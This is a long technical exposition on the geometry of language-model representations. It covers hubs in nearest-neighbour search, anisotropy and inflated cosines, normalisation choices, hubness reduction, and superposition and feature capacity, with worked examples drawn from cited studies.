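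Hubs alone do not make a search wrong. In the labelled data sets of the 2009 paper, the share of neighbour-list entries whose label differed from the query point's had almost no correlation with skewness, but a correlation of 0.85 with how often points of different classes shared a cluster. Hubs mostly change how the errors are distributed, because a hub with the wrong label adds an error to every list it appears on.

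### Why points near the mean win

The squared distance from a query x to a candidate y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. The first term is the same for all candidates, so their order depends only on |y|² − 2x·y. Since |y|² doesn't depend on the query, a candidate with a small norm has the same advantage in every search.

For Gaussian data at d = 4,096, a candidate's squared length averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2d), or 90.5. Twice its dot product with a typical query averages 0, with a standard deviation of 2√d, or 128. A candidate whose squared length is two standard deviations below average therefore has an expected squared distance to the query 181 smaller than that of an average candidate. This is about 1.4 standard deviations of the dot-product term, and the ratio 2√(2d)/(2√d) = √2 is the same for every d.

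An advantage of this size matters because only extreme candidates get onto a list. With 10,000 points and q = 5, a candidate has to be among the nearest 1 in 2,000. When d is large, a candidate of average length needs a dot product 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, so it appears on only about 0.3 lists on average. A candidate two standard deviations shorter than average needs a dot product only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and appears on about 44 lists. One that is three standard deviations shorter appears on about 280, while one that is two standard deviations longer will almost certainly appear on none.

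In three dimensions, a typical query among 10,000 Gaussian points has its five nearest neighbours within a distance of about 0.2, so being near the centre of the data doesn't make a point a near neighbour of queries that lie elsewhere. At d = 4,096, no point is that close to the query. A candidate whose length is two standard deviations below the mean is about 89.5 from the other points on average, compared with about 90.5 for a typical candidate. A hub is therefore still far from the other points, but slightly less far than a typical point is.

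Radovanović and colleagues compare two points in Gaussian data, one at the average distance from the centre and the other two standard deviations closer. They prove that once the dimension d is large enough, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps growing with d. In their simulations, the rank correlation between how often a point appears among other points' nearest neighbours and its distance from the mean was −0.05 at d = 3 and about −0.9 at d = 20 and d = 100.

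Most real data form clusters. Hubs then tend to lie near the cluster centres rather than the overall mean, so a hub can still be good evidence of which cluster a query belongs to.

### Hubs in five language models

In *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni searched for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each (Pythia, OPT, OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3). They gave each model three sets of 50,000 contexts, one set each from novels (Bookcorpus), Wikipedia (WikiText-103) and a mixed collection of texts (Pile10k). Each context was a 20-word passage cut at random. They set q = 10 and called a point a hub if it appeared on at least 100 lists.

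They ran three kinds of search. The first looked for the contexts nearest to each context, using the last layer's activation at the last token. The second looked for the tokens nearest to each token, using the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The third looked for the tokens "nearest" to each context, using the comparison a model makes when it predicts the next token. The model takes the dot product of the last activation with each token's vector and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The "nearest" tokens are the ten most probable ones.

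The table gives the number of hubs in each search, with Pile10k as the source of the contexts.

| Model | Contexts, by distance | Tokens, by distance | Tokens, by cosine | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 219 | 213 | 540 |
| OPT | 181 | 121 | 131 | 536 |
| OLMo | 41 | 182 | 2 | 519 |
| Mistral | 292 | 92 | 42 | 527 |
| Llama 3 | 85 | 154 | 157 | 501 |

In all five models, no distances between contexts were close to zero, which Nielsen and colleagues take as a sign of distance concentration. For Pythia on Bookcorpus, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20. The distances still varied much more than distances between Gaussian vectors would.

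The hubs among contexts looked arbitrary. One of Llama's was a row of hexadecimal numbers, and an unfinished remark about what people do "for a longer period" was among the top five hubs of both OLMo and OPT. Nielsen and colleagues read nearest-neighbor lists that contained hubs and found that the hubs, which they call nuisance hubs, were largely unrelated in meaning to the contexts whose lists they were on. However, a last-layer activation mainly serves to predict the next token, so two passages on different subjects could be close because similar words can follow them. Reading the passages for their subject cannot rule this out.

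High dimension alone does not explain the hubs between contexts. On Pile10k, Pythia had no such hubs after 512 training steps and 404 at the end of training, although the dimension d was the same throughout. Training must have changed how the activations were distributed, perhaps by raising their intrinsic dimension.

### Junk tokens and short vectors

Only Pythia and OPT showed the gap near zero in distances between vocabulary items. OLMo, Mistral and Llama had some distances close to zero, but they had hubs too. The only real exception was OLMo with cosines, where two tokens barely passed the threshold. One OPT token was on the nearest-neighbor lists of 49,567 others, almost the entire vocabulary.

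Most of these hubs were junk: long runs of spaces, control characters, a padding token and a placeholder called "madeupword0000". OLMo's hubs were instead fragments of words, such as "glimp" and "supernat". How often a hub appeared on nearest-neighbor lists had no clear relation to its frequency in text.

Many such hubs probably arise because their vectors are short. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) studies the input embedding tables of language models, which hold the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Many tables contain some unusually short vectors. If the other vectors have length L and point in many different directions, they are about 1.41L apart. A vector near the origin is only about L away from each of them, so it appears on all of their nearest-neighbor lists. The same effect occurs in Gaussian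 data, but it is far smaller there.

In Qwen 3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the vectors included the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the other vectors. This can mislead researchers who use neighbour distances to estimate intrinsic dimension, for example. Some estimators compare the distances from a point to its first few neighbours and give a high estimate when those distances are nearly equal. If those neighbours are all short vectors near the origin, the distances are nearly equal whatever the dimension of the other vectors.

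For Pythia's tables, one such estimator gave 27 for the model with 160 million parameters and 122 for the one with 12 billion. Earlier researchers had reported this increase as growth in intrinsic dimension. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates were between about 10 and 17 at every size. Removing a random tenth instead slightly raised the estimate in the Pythia models where he tried it. In the smallest model, putting back a quarter of the short vectors raised the estimate from 10 to 26, which restored nearly the whole effect. These controls are strong evidence that short vectors inflated the estimates.

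Quemy left the unembedding matrix for future work, but the five-model study by Nielsen and colleagues allows a partial check of whether length explains the hubs, because cosines ignore length. When they replaced distances with cosines, the number of hubs in OLMo fell from 182 to 2, so length explains nearly all of them. In Llama, the largest number of neighbor lists containing a single token fell from 75,630 to 9,633, but the number of hubs stayed about the same, so some junk tokens must also have unusual directions.

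### Hubs in next-token prediction

The hubs in prediction are frequent tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely predictions for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 contexts. The number of contexts in which a hub made the top ten tended to rise with its frequency in the type of text being predicted. For Pythia on Pile10k, these counts had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the hubs' frequencies in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with those in Bookcorpus.

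These hubs don't appear to hurt prediction. When Pythia's top guess on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% when it wasn't. All five models were more accurate when their top guess was a hub, by 5 to 11 percentage points across all three sets of contexts. This suggests that the hubs aren't just noise, but it doesn't prove that they improve prediction, because contexts that call for a comma may be easier than those that call for a rare noun.

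Nielsen and colleagues also prove that distance concentration cannot be the cause. They define the distance between a context x and a token y as 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives y after x. The vocabulary size V stays fixed as d grows.

1. The probabilities for each context add up to 1, so the average distance over all tokens is 1 − 1/V in any number of dimensions.
2. The variance of the distance is the average over contexts of (1/V) Σ (p(y|x) − 1/V)², where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only if every token has the same probability.
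3. Unless the predictions approach equal probabilities for all tokens in every context, the variance does not tend to zero as d grows. The relative variance then doesn't tend to zero either.
4. By the converse theorem of Durrant and Kabán, the distances do not concentrate.

The theorem rules out a loss of contrast in the limit, but the relative variance doesn't measure how much contrast there is. Suppose a model gives one of 50,000 tokens a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly. Because only one token is much closer than the others, the relative variance is about 0.000005, a hundredth of the figure for squared distances between Gaussian vectors at d = 4,096. Yet the relative contrast is about 1, since the best token is at distance 0.5 and all the others are at almost exactly 1.

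Applying softmax to other searches does not make the theorem apply to them. When Nielsen and colleagues compared tokens with tokens this way, the probabilities were nearly equal. When they compared contexts with contexts, each context was close to itself and far from almost all the others.

The dot product also suggests how a frequent token could get onto so many lists. Each activation is the mean activation plus a deviation, so its dot product with a token's vector is the sum of a contribution from the mean and one from the deviation. For a given token, the mean's contribution is the same in every context. If the token's vector points along the mean, this contribution raises the token's score in every prediction. This would be a simple way for a model to favour frequent tokens, but it is a guess, because Nielsen and colleagues did not establish how the hubs arise.

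### Why unrelated activations have high cosines

The mean has a more direct effect on cosines. Let μ be the mean of the activations, and let two unrelated activations be μ + u and μ + w, where u and w are independent deviations that average zero. Let s be the spread, defined so that s² is the average squared length of a deviation over all d coordinates. The dot product of the two activations is

(μ + u)·(μ + w) = |μ|² + μ·u + μ·w + u·w.

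The last three terms average zero, and they are small if the deviations spread over many directions. The squared length of each activation is about |μ|² + s². Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cosine ≈ |μ|²/(|μ|² + s²).

If the mean vector is three times as long as the spread around it, vectors that share only the mean have a cosine of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Anisotropy usually refers to this clustering around a common direction.

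Researchers also measure it by the mean-norm ratio, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio and the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs. When the vectors have similar lengths, the ratio is about |μ|/√(|μ|² + s²), which is the square root of the average cosine.

| Length of mean ÷ spread | Mean-norm ratio | Cosine of unrelated vectors |
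|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

A researcher who knows the baseline c, the average cosine of unrelated vectors, can still interpret a raw cosine r between two activations. If the activations' deviations from the mean have typical lengths, the cosine between those deviations is about (r − c)/(1 − c). With a baseline of 0.9, a raw cosine of 0.9 corresponds to zero between the deviations, and a raw cosine of 0.95 corresponds to 0.5, which would be a strong relation in thousands of dimensions.

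Inflated cosines therefore don't necessarily make a ranking worse. When the mean is much longer than the vectors' typical deviation from it, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The small angles between them are then proportional to the distances between their deviations, apart from any difference along the mean, so ranking by cosine gives nearly the same order as ranking by Euclidean distance.

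This also explains an odd result in the simulations of Radovanović and colleagues. Cosines produced hubs when the coordinates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but not for Gaussian vectors centred on the origin. Centred Gaussian vectors point evenly in all directions, so no direction is more central than any other. Coordinates between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5, so the vectors' directions form a cap around the mean direction, and those near the middle of the cap become hubs. Switching from distances to cosines can remove hubs only if the data have no large mean.

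### Dominant coordinates

A single coordinate can produce a large mean. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, one always equal to 200 and the rest independent standard normal. The mean has length 200 and the squared spread is 4,095, so the cosine of two unrelated activations is about 40,000/44,095, or 0.91. Without that coordinate, the cosine would be about 0, with a typical deviation of 0.016. The coordinate doesn't change the Euclidean distance between the activations, because its shared value cancels in the subtraction.

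If the large coordinate varies, it also affects distances. With a standard deviation of 40, it adds 2 × 40² = 3,200 to the average squared distance, while the other 4,095 coordinates together add 8,190. The large coordinate then accounts for 28% of the average squared distance.

Real networks have coordinates like this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reviews how researchers discovered them. In 2019, Ethayarajh documented anisotropy in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few coordinates dominate similarity measures while contributing little to a model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues described "massive activations" in 2024, which are extremely large values that hardly change with the text and act as a constant bias. Other researchers have connected such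 outliers to attention sinks, which are uninformative positions, usually the first token, that receive a lot of attention.

Adler and colleagues subtract the mean before computing any metrics. Their method predicts the average activation of each token in the vocabulary from layer to layer, and its predictions improved when they also left out the dominant coordinates. This fits the view that these coordinates carry little information about the text.

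### How narrowly activations cluster

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) still finds strong anisotropy in a language model's activations for 169 demographic categories. The mean-norm ratio is 0.950, so by the formula, unrelated activations should have a cosine of about 0.90. At one of the middle layers, the median measured cosine was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.73. Part of the shared direction may come from what the prompts have in common, since they all describe people.

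*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats and quantum mechanics, produced final states with an average cosine of 0.9999. The mean of these states must have been about 100 times as long as a typical state's distance from it. Averaging the model's outputs over all the tokens of each sentence instead lowered the average cosine to 0.453.

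The anisotropy therefore depends on which of a model's vectors are measured, so one figure per model is of little use. States with a cosine of 0.9999 may still contain information about the sentences, because their deviations from the mean, though only about 1% of its length, could differ systematically.

Some researchers also use "anisotropic" for vectors that vary in only a few directions, even if their mean is small. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) analyses the vectors that each layer of a Llama model adds to the activation. Most of their variation lies in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. To measure chance cosines, the paper compares the vectors that neighbouring layers add at different tokens. The average cosine was −0.004, so these vectors have no common direction that would inflate it. But the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 that evenly spread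 directions would give.

The difference matters for the paper's main question, which is whether a layer partly cancels what the previous one added. The paper counts a cosine below −0.1 as a sign of cancellation. If directions were evenly spread, −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, but against the real baseline it is only about three. A researcher therefore needs the mean and standard deviation of the cosines between unrelated pairs.

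### Centring, standardising and normalising

Centring means subtracting the mean of the data from every vector. It removes the common part that inflates cosines, but it leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, so it cannot remove hubs from a search by distance. Searching by cosine after centring can remove the hubs that arise because they are close to the mean, as in the Gaussian simulations.

The information that centring removes depends on the data used to compute the mean. If every text in a sample is in French, the strength of the French feature is part of the mean, and subtracting the mean removes it. This is useful for a search among French texts, but a researcher who wants to know what an activation represents loses the information that the text is in French.

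*Readable, Faithful, Used* gives an example of centring making results worse. The paper compares a model's activations for demographic categories with survey data. At one layer, centring raised the correlation over all pairs of categories from 0.185 to 0.301. But the researchers needed comparisons within one type of category, such as combinations of age and political party. Centring lowered the correlation in all three types they tested, in one of them from 0.455 to 0.375, so they decided not to use it. One possible reason for the drop is that raw cosines around a large mean depend on the lengths of the deviations from it, while cosines after centring do not, and how far a category lies from the average may be informative.

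Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example with one coordinate of 200 ± 40, the large coordinate then adds as much to the squared distance as any other. But every coordinate that contains only noise also adds the same amount, which can make a search worse.

Standardising also changes the angles between feature directions. In the toy layer with three numbers, French has the direction (1, 0, 0) and cities have (0.6, 0, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If the standard deviation is 2 for the first coordinate and 1 for the third, the city direction becomes (0.3, 0, 0.8) and the cosine falls to 0.35. The cosine now depends partly on how often French texts occur in the sample. Standardising does not prevent hubs either. Radovanović and colleagues standardised most of their 50 data sets before they measured the skewness.

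Researchers can also remove the dominant coordinates. This makes sense for comparing the content of texts, but it would be a mistake when studying attention sinks, because these coordinates may be part of the mechanism.

Normalising scales every vector to length one, which discards its original length. Many language models do something similar before each attention or neuron layer, using an operation called RMSNorm that divides the activation by its length and multiplies the coordinates by fixed factors. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping the activations' lengths.

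Naihin and Stambler then applied this to SAEs. A standard SAE scores each latent by a dot product, so a long activation gets high scores even if its direction fits poorly. They made the score proportional to |x|^a times the cosine, where x is the activation after subtracting a fixed offset, and learned a during training. An exponent of 1 gives a dot product and 0 gives a cosine. The learned value was about 0.26. The best single latent then identified a labelled property of a text with an average accuracy of 81% across eight data sets, compared with 67% for the standard SAE.

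Length still mattered in some cases. The standard SAE did better on sentiment, and the advantage of cosines disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation. When *a* was fixed at zero, most latents stopped responding to anything, because the SAE also has to rebuild the activation at its full length.

Normalising very short vectors can also create problems. In GLM-4.7's embedding table, Quemy found 485 vectors with almost no length that all pointed the same way. Scaled to length one, they formed a tight group and supplied all the nearest neighbours of the tokens close to it. After scaling, one estimate of the table's intrinsic dimension rose from 71 to 90, while removing the shortest tenth of the vectors brought it down to 18.

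Neither RMSNorm nor LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the data. RMSNorm subtracts nothing, and LayerNorm subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates. The network therefore works with directions that include the data mean, and a cosine computed after centring measures a similarity that the network may not use.

### Hubness reduction

Most methods for removing hubs use either centring or scaling, according to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025). Scaling methods estimate how close each candidate is to queries in general and correct for it.

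For example, in Gaussian data, the average squared distance from a candidate y to the other points is |y|² + d. Subtracting this from the squared distance to a query x leaves |x|² − d − 2x·y. The |y|² term cancels, so short candidates no longer have an advantage. Cross-domain similarity local scaling, a widely used method, applies the same idea to cosines. It doubles the cosine between x and y and subtracts the average cosine of each with its own q nearest neighbours. A junk token that is close to everything has a high average, so it loses most of its advantage.

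These methods discard a candidate's general closeness, which is noise only in some searches. Nielsen and colleagues recommend hubness reduction for comparing contexts with contexts or tokens with tokens. They advise against it for next-token prediction, where some tokens are close to many contexts because they often come next. Subtracting that closeness would remove what the model has learned about word frequency.

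The correction also depends on the sample of queries used to estimate it. In Pythia's predictions, the hubs' counts matched word frequencies in the input text much better than word frequencies in another collection. A correction estimated on novels could therefore penalise the wrong candidates in a search through encyclopedia articles.

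## Fitting more features than dimensions

Hubs and inflated cosines depend on where whole activation vectors lie. This section covers the feature directions that add up to those vectors. The toy layer gave a false reading for the city feature with only four directions in three dimensions. A language model with a few thousand dimensions may need directions for millions of features, and with that many, some false readings are unavoidable. How many features a layer can hold depends on how large the false readings get and how many features are active at once.

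### Toy networks with known features

Earlier papers had speculated about superposition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form by producing it in small networks. These networks are trained to compress a list of m feature strengths into d numbers and then restore the list. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network builds the activation vector from the feature directions as in the toy layer. To restore a strength, it takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

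In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

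Replacing negative results with zero is what makes this possible. Without that step, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were. The loss of such a linear network is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |vᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)²,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, Iᵢ is its importance and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but once no perpendicular direction is left, it raises the second by at least as much. In a network that replaces negative results with zero, a negative dot product between two directions does no harm as long as only one of the two features is active.

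A network with one dimension and two equally important features, each active with probability p, illustrates the trade-off. If the network represents only one feature, it minimizes the error on the other by always outputting that feature's average strength, and the expected squared error is the variance, p/3 − p²/4. If it gives the features opposite directions, 1 and −1, it makes errors only when both are active, which has probability p². Both outputs are then off by the smaller of the two strengths, and the squared errors add up to 1/3 on average, so the expected error is p²/3. This second option, superposition, is better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 it has about a ninth of the error.

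Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this task while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring that feature, giving it the whole dimension and having both features share the dimension.

The pentagon also needs the added constants. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. A network could remove these false readings by giving each direction a length of 1.2 and subtracting 0.45 from every reading. A feature at full strength then reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours read zero. But a large constant also causes errors, because a feature at half strength reads only 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used only a slight negative constant.

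With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the networks arranged the features in several kinds of small shapes. Elhage and colleagues calculated each feature's share of a dimension and found that the shares clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 (four features at the corners of a tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). The shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neatness is partly specific to their toy model, and say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

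### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

With thousands of dimensions, features can overlap less than they do in the pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard argument to count the nearly perpendicular directions.

1. Build each direction from d coordinates, each of them 1/√d or −1/√d with a random sign. Every direction then has length one, and the cosine between two of them is the average of d random signs.
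2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the size of this cosine exceeds c is at most 2·exp(−dc²/2).
3. A set of m directions has fewer than m²/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair exceeds c is at most the sum of the chances for the single pairs (the union bound), so it is below m²·exp(−dc²/2).
4. Setting this to one half gives m = exp(dc²/4)/√2. A random set of that size has at least an even chance of keeping every cosine within c, so such a set must exist.

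At d = 4,096, the formula guarantees about 20,000 directions for c = 0.1 and about 4 × 10^17 for c = 0.2. Doubling the dimension to 8,192 raises the number at c = 0.1 to about 550 million.

The true maximum can be much higher than the guaranteed number. At c = 0.05, the formula guarantees only nine directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones fit. Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the chance that two random directions have a large cosine. At c = 0.1, which is 6.4 standard deviations from the mean, a closer estimate of that chance gives about 80,000 directions instead of 20,000.

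### Capacity estimates from real embeddings

Applying such a count to a real model requires knowing how large a cosine the model tolerates. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates this from the input embedding tables of dozens of language models. It sets the tolerance at the mean of all pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations, on the view that larger cosines reflect real relationships between tokens, such as "cat" and "cats". The models fell into two classes. One had tolerances above 0.2, and nearly all the models in it used the same table for input and output. The other had tolerances below 0.1 and included Llama 2 7B, with 0.0645 at d = 4,096.

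Guha fitted a formula to the largest cosine in sets of random vectors. At Llama's tolerance, the formula allows only 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training packs directions far more tightly than random sampling does. To imitate this, Guha used gradient descent to push apart sets of up to 32,000 vectors, then fitted new formulas to the results. The most detailed formula allows about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

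The comparison with chance is flawed because the two tolerances measure different things. The formula's tolerance is the largest cosine in a set, but many of Llama's token pairs have cosines above 0.0645. By Guha's measure, the mean plus two standard deviations, random vectors at d = 4,096 have a tolerance of 0.031, however many vectors there are. With that tolerance, the formula gives room for only about four directions, so it would fail for random vectors too. Llama's tolerance is about twice that of random vectors, which is no sign of tighter packing.

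The 40 million figure is also an extrapolation from at most 32,000 vectors. A simpler formula that Guha fitted to the same data gives about 2 billion. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. He also notes that feature directions may not follow the same geometry as embeddings.

In the second class, models with more dimensions had smaller tolerances, and Guha suggests that these models may favour reliable reading over capacity. But the value for random vectors, 2/√d, also falls as d increases, from 0.044 at d = 2,048 to 0.022 at d = 8,192. A fair comparison between models would have to account for this baseline.

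### Why features must be sparse

A count of directions says nothing about how many features can be active together. Suppose a network reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with vᵢ, and all directions have length one. If zⱼ is the strength of feature j, the result is

zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. This sum is the interference.

Suppose 64 features are active with strength 1, and their directions all have a cosine of 0.1 with the direction of an absent feature. Projecting the activation onto the absent feature's direction then gives 6.4, more than six times what that feature would contribute if it were active with strength 1. This is the worst case when no cosine exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. If the directions and signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. In d dimensions, each contribution has a typical size of 1/√d, so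 the sum of k of them has a typical size of √(k/d), which is 0.125 for k = 64 and d = 4,096.

Even the typical case requires sparsity. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 20,000 features, and a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. The table shows how many absent features would pass this test on average.

| Active features | Typical interference | False readings |
|---|---|---|
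| 16 | 0.06 | practically 0 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.6 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 450 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 3,000 |

With 256 active features, the false readings outnumber the true ones. If all 20,000 features were active, the typical interference would be 2.2, and a single reading would give little information about its own feature.

Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions in their toy networks only doubled the number of features a network learned. Each feature was active for a fixed share of inputs, so k grew in proportion to m. This probably explains the lack of exponential growth, because if √(k/d) is to stay constant, k can grow only in proportion to d, and so can m. A layer can use the exponential number of directions only if k stays small as m grows.

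Interference also makes a network's weights harder to study. Because feature directions overlap, the calculated weight between one feature and another in a later layer can be non-zero even when the two have no real connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to understanding the whole model.

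### Linear and non-linear decoding

A more elaborate reader can remove much of the interference. In the toy layer, the contract's activation was (2, 3, 0), and four strengths reproduce it exactly if they have the form

(2 − 0.6t, 3, −0.8t, t),

where t is the strength of the city feature. The dot product suggests t = 1.2, and the absolute values of the four strengths then add up to 6.44. At t = 0, they add up to 5, which is the smallest possible total. A reader that looks for the smallest total therefore finds the right code, (2, 3, 0, 0).

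This method comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. A classical result is that, with suitably chosen feature directions, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover exactly every code in which at most k of the m features are active. The formula omits a constant factor, so it shows how the required number of dimensions grows but can't be used to calculate that number.

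Finding the smallest total requires considering all the features together, which a single layer of a network cannot do because each neuron only takes one dot product, adds a constant and applies a simple function. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions a layer needs if the next layer has to recover every feature with a dot product. They allow an error of up to ε for strengths between −1 and 1, and this limit must hold for every possible combination of k active features.

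If all cosines are below ε/k, the interference from k features stays below ε even in the worst case. Setting c = ε/k in the count of directions shows that about k²·log(m)/ε² dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, so no choice of directions can improve much on random ones.

1. Arrange the readings in a table with one row for each feature being read and one column for each active feature. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. Since all the information passes through d numbers, the table has rank at most d, which means that at most d of its rows are independent.
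2. A theorem by Noga Alon says that a large table with 1s on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair in which one interferes with the reading of the other by more than ε/k.
3. If every group of that size contains such a pair, there must be many such pairs in total. By Turán's theorem on graphs, at least one feature has 2k others that interfere with it this strongly.
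4. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction. When those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

Doubling the number of active features thus roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed for linear reading but only about doubles the number needed for compressed sensing. For k = 64 and ε = 0.5, the lower bound applies only if the layer has more than about 5 million features.

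Adding a constant to a linear readout and replacing negative results with zero does not help much. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for such readouts when features are either present or absent. If the output is always higher when a feature is present than when it is absent, the dot product must be higher too, because neither step can reverse the order of two values. The limit also applies to the standard SAE encoder, which has this form.

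In the toy networks, by contrast, replacing negative readings with zero made a large difference. Those networks had to reproduce each feature's exact strength, and the step removed small false readings that would have added to the squared error. Garg and colleagues already tolerate errors below ε, and the step cannot correct a false reading as large as a real one.

With k = 64, ε = 0.5 and 20,000 features, the argument from random directions needs about 670,000 dimensions to guarantee the limit for every combination, while 20,000 would be enough to give every feature its own. The argument starts to save dimensions only at around a million features. If the limit only has to hold for most inputs, and directions and signs are random, it is enough for d to be at least about 2k·ln(m)/ε², or roughly 5,100 in this example. This requirement grows in proportion to k, as in compressed sensing. The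 guarantee requires d to grow with k² because it includes the rarest and worst combinations. Those combinations matter for a real network only if features that occur together tend to push other readings in the same direction.

### Feature directions that are almost parallel

So far, we have used the same vector to add a feature and to read it. Garg and colleagues separate the feature direction v, which the network adds, from the probe direction u, which a reader uses to take the dot product with the activation. Accurate reading requires u·v to be close to 1 when u and v belong to the same feature and close to 0 when they belong to different features. Feature directions need not be perpendicular to each other.

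For example, the feature directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. The probe (0.5, 5) has a dot product of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with the first and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with the second, so it reads the first feature without interference from the second. The probe (0.5, −5) does the same for the second feature.

Garg and colleagues prove that this also works with exponentially many features. They build the feature directions and probes from nearly perpendicular vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, adding one shared vector to every feature direction and another to every probe. The two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, so they contribute almost nothing to the dot product of a probe and a feature direction. That dot product is about 1 when the probe and direction belong to the same feature and about 0 when they don't.

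If the shared vectors are three times as long as each c, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. A feature's own direction and probe have a cosine of about 0.1. The shared vectors inflate the cosines between directions and between probes, just as a large mean inflates the cosines between activations.

Such arrangements need long vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the probe has a length of about 5, so it multiplies any noise along its direction by about 5. Garg and colleagues show that limiting the lengths also limits the angles. If feature directions and probes are no longer than 1 and the reading error is at most 0.01, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.15 on the cosine between two feature directions. The bound rises to 0.59 at a maximum length of 1.1, and at 2 there is no bound. Each feature's direction and probe must coincide, and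 different features must be perpendicular, only when the maximum length is 1 and the error approaches zero.

An SAE's decoder contains the feature directions, and its encoder contains the probes. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which of the two is a feature's "true" vector, and they answer that a feature has both. The dot product of one feature's decoder vector with another's encoder vector shows whether the first feature disturbs the reading of the second. A high cosine between two decoder vectors therefore doesn't show that the SAE confuses the two features, or that they have similar meanings.

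The theorem only shows which arrangements are possible. The angles in the arrangement that training produces can still carry information about the features.

### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues found that the angles between features depend on which features occur together. When two features were always active at the same time, the toy networks tended to make them perpendicular if there was room. With less room, they placed the two side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, because the resulting negative readings did no harm.

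In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) extended this to the correlations in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and represented each chunk of text as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of those words appeared in it. They then trained the same kind of network to compress these lists into at most about a thousand dimensions.

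Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength, and both are represented by the same vector of length 0.71. The dot product of this vector with itself is 0.5, so each feature gets half of its correct reading from itself and half from the other. The squared lengths of the two features' vectors add up to 1, compared with 2 for perpendicular vectors of length one. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing a vector in this way.

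In the trained networks, "December" contributed to the reading of "Christmas", which made the reading more accurate when both words were present. The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled out, so a text that mentioned every month did not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

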